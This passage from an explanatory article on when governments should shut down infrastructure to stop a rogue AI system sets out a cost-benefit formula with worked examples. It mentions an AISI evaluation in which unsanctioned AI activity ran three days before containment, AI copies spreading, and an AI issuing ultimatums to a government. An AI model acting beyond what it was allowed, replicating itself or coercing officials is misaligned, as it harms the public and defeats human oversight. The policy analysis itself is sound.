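The harm from a shutdown depends mainly on how much officials have to disconnect. AISI lost little by stopping its evaluations. Closing a commercial data centre could interrupt payments, hospital records and government services for people who have never used the dangerous model. Gruetzemacher warns that supply chains depend on digital networks, so several days without them could cause severe shortages. A widespread loss of power would directly threaten people who rely on medical equipment, and interruptions to water and food could affect billions.

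He suggests taking a measure only when the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the measure itself would cause. Officials would also have to consider whether the danger is real and whether the shutdown would work. Let p be the chance that the system will cause a disaster unless stopped, s the chance that the shutdown would prevent it, L the loss from the disaster and C the cost of the shutdown. The shutdown is worthwhile if:

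p × s × L > C

Suppose the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. Closing one data centre does 1 unit of harm and has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the system, so it is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.2 per cent. If copies have already spread and closing that data centre has only a 5 per cent chance of working, the threshold rises to 2 per cent. For a national network shutdown that does 300 units of harm and has a 60 per cent chance of working, the threshold is 50 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why officials should be readier to close one data centre early than to shut down a national network later.

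How quickly a government can stop an AI system depends on how soon someone notices the problem, as well as on who has the authority to act. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. A law that allowed a minister to close a data centre in ten minutes would have saved very little of that time. AISI has since decided to monitor its evaluations as they run.

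A hostile state might also imitate a rogue AI system to frighten a government into switching off its own networks, which would do more damage than the state could easily cause by hacking. Officials should therefore ask what evidence they have that the system exists, apart from the threat and a few disruptions that a human hacker could have caused.

A government has better options in such a crisis if it has already invested in backups. If hospitals can run for a week without outside power and shops can sell food without a network connection, a shutdown does less harm and the threat of one is somewhat weaker. These preparations would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so a government can justify many of them without deciding how likely an AI ultimatum is.
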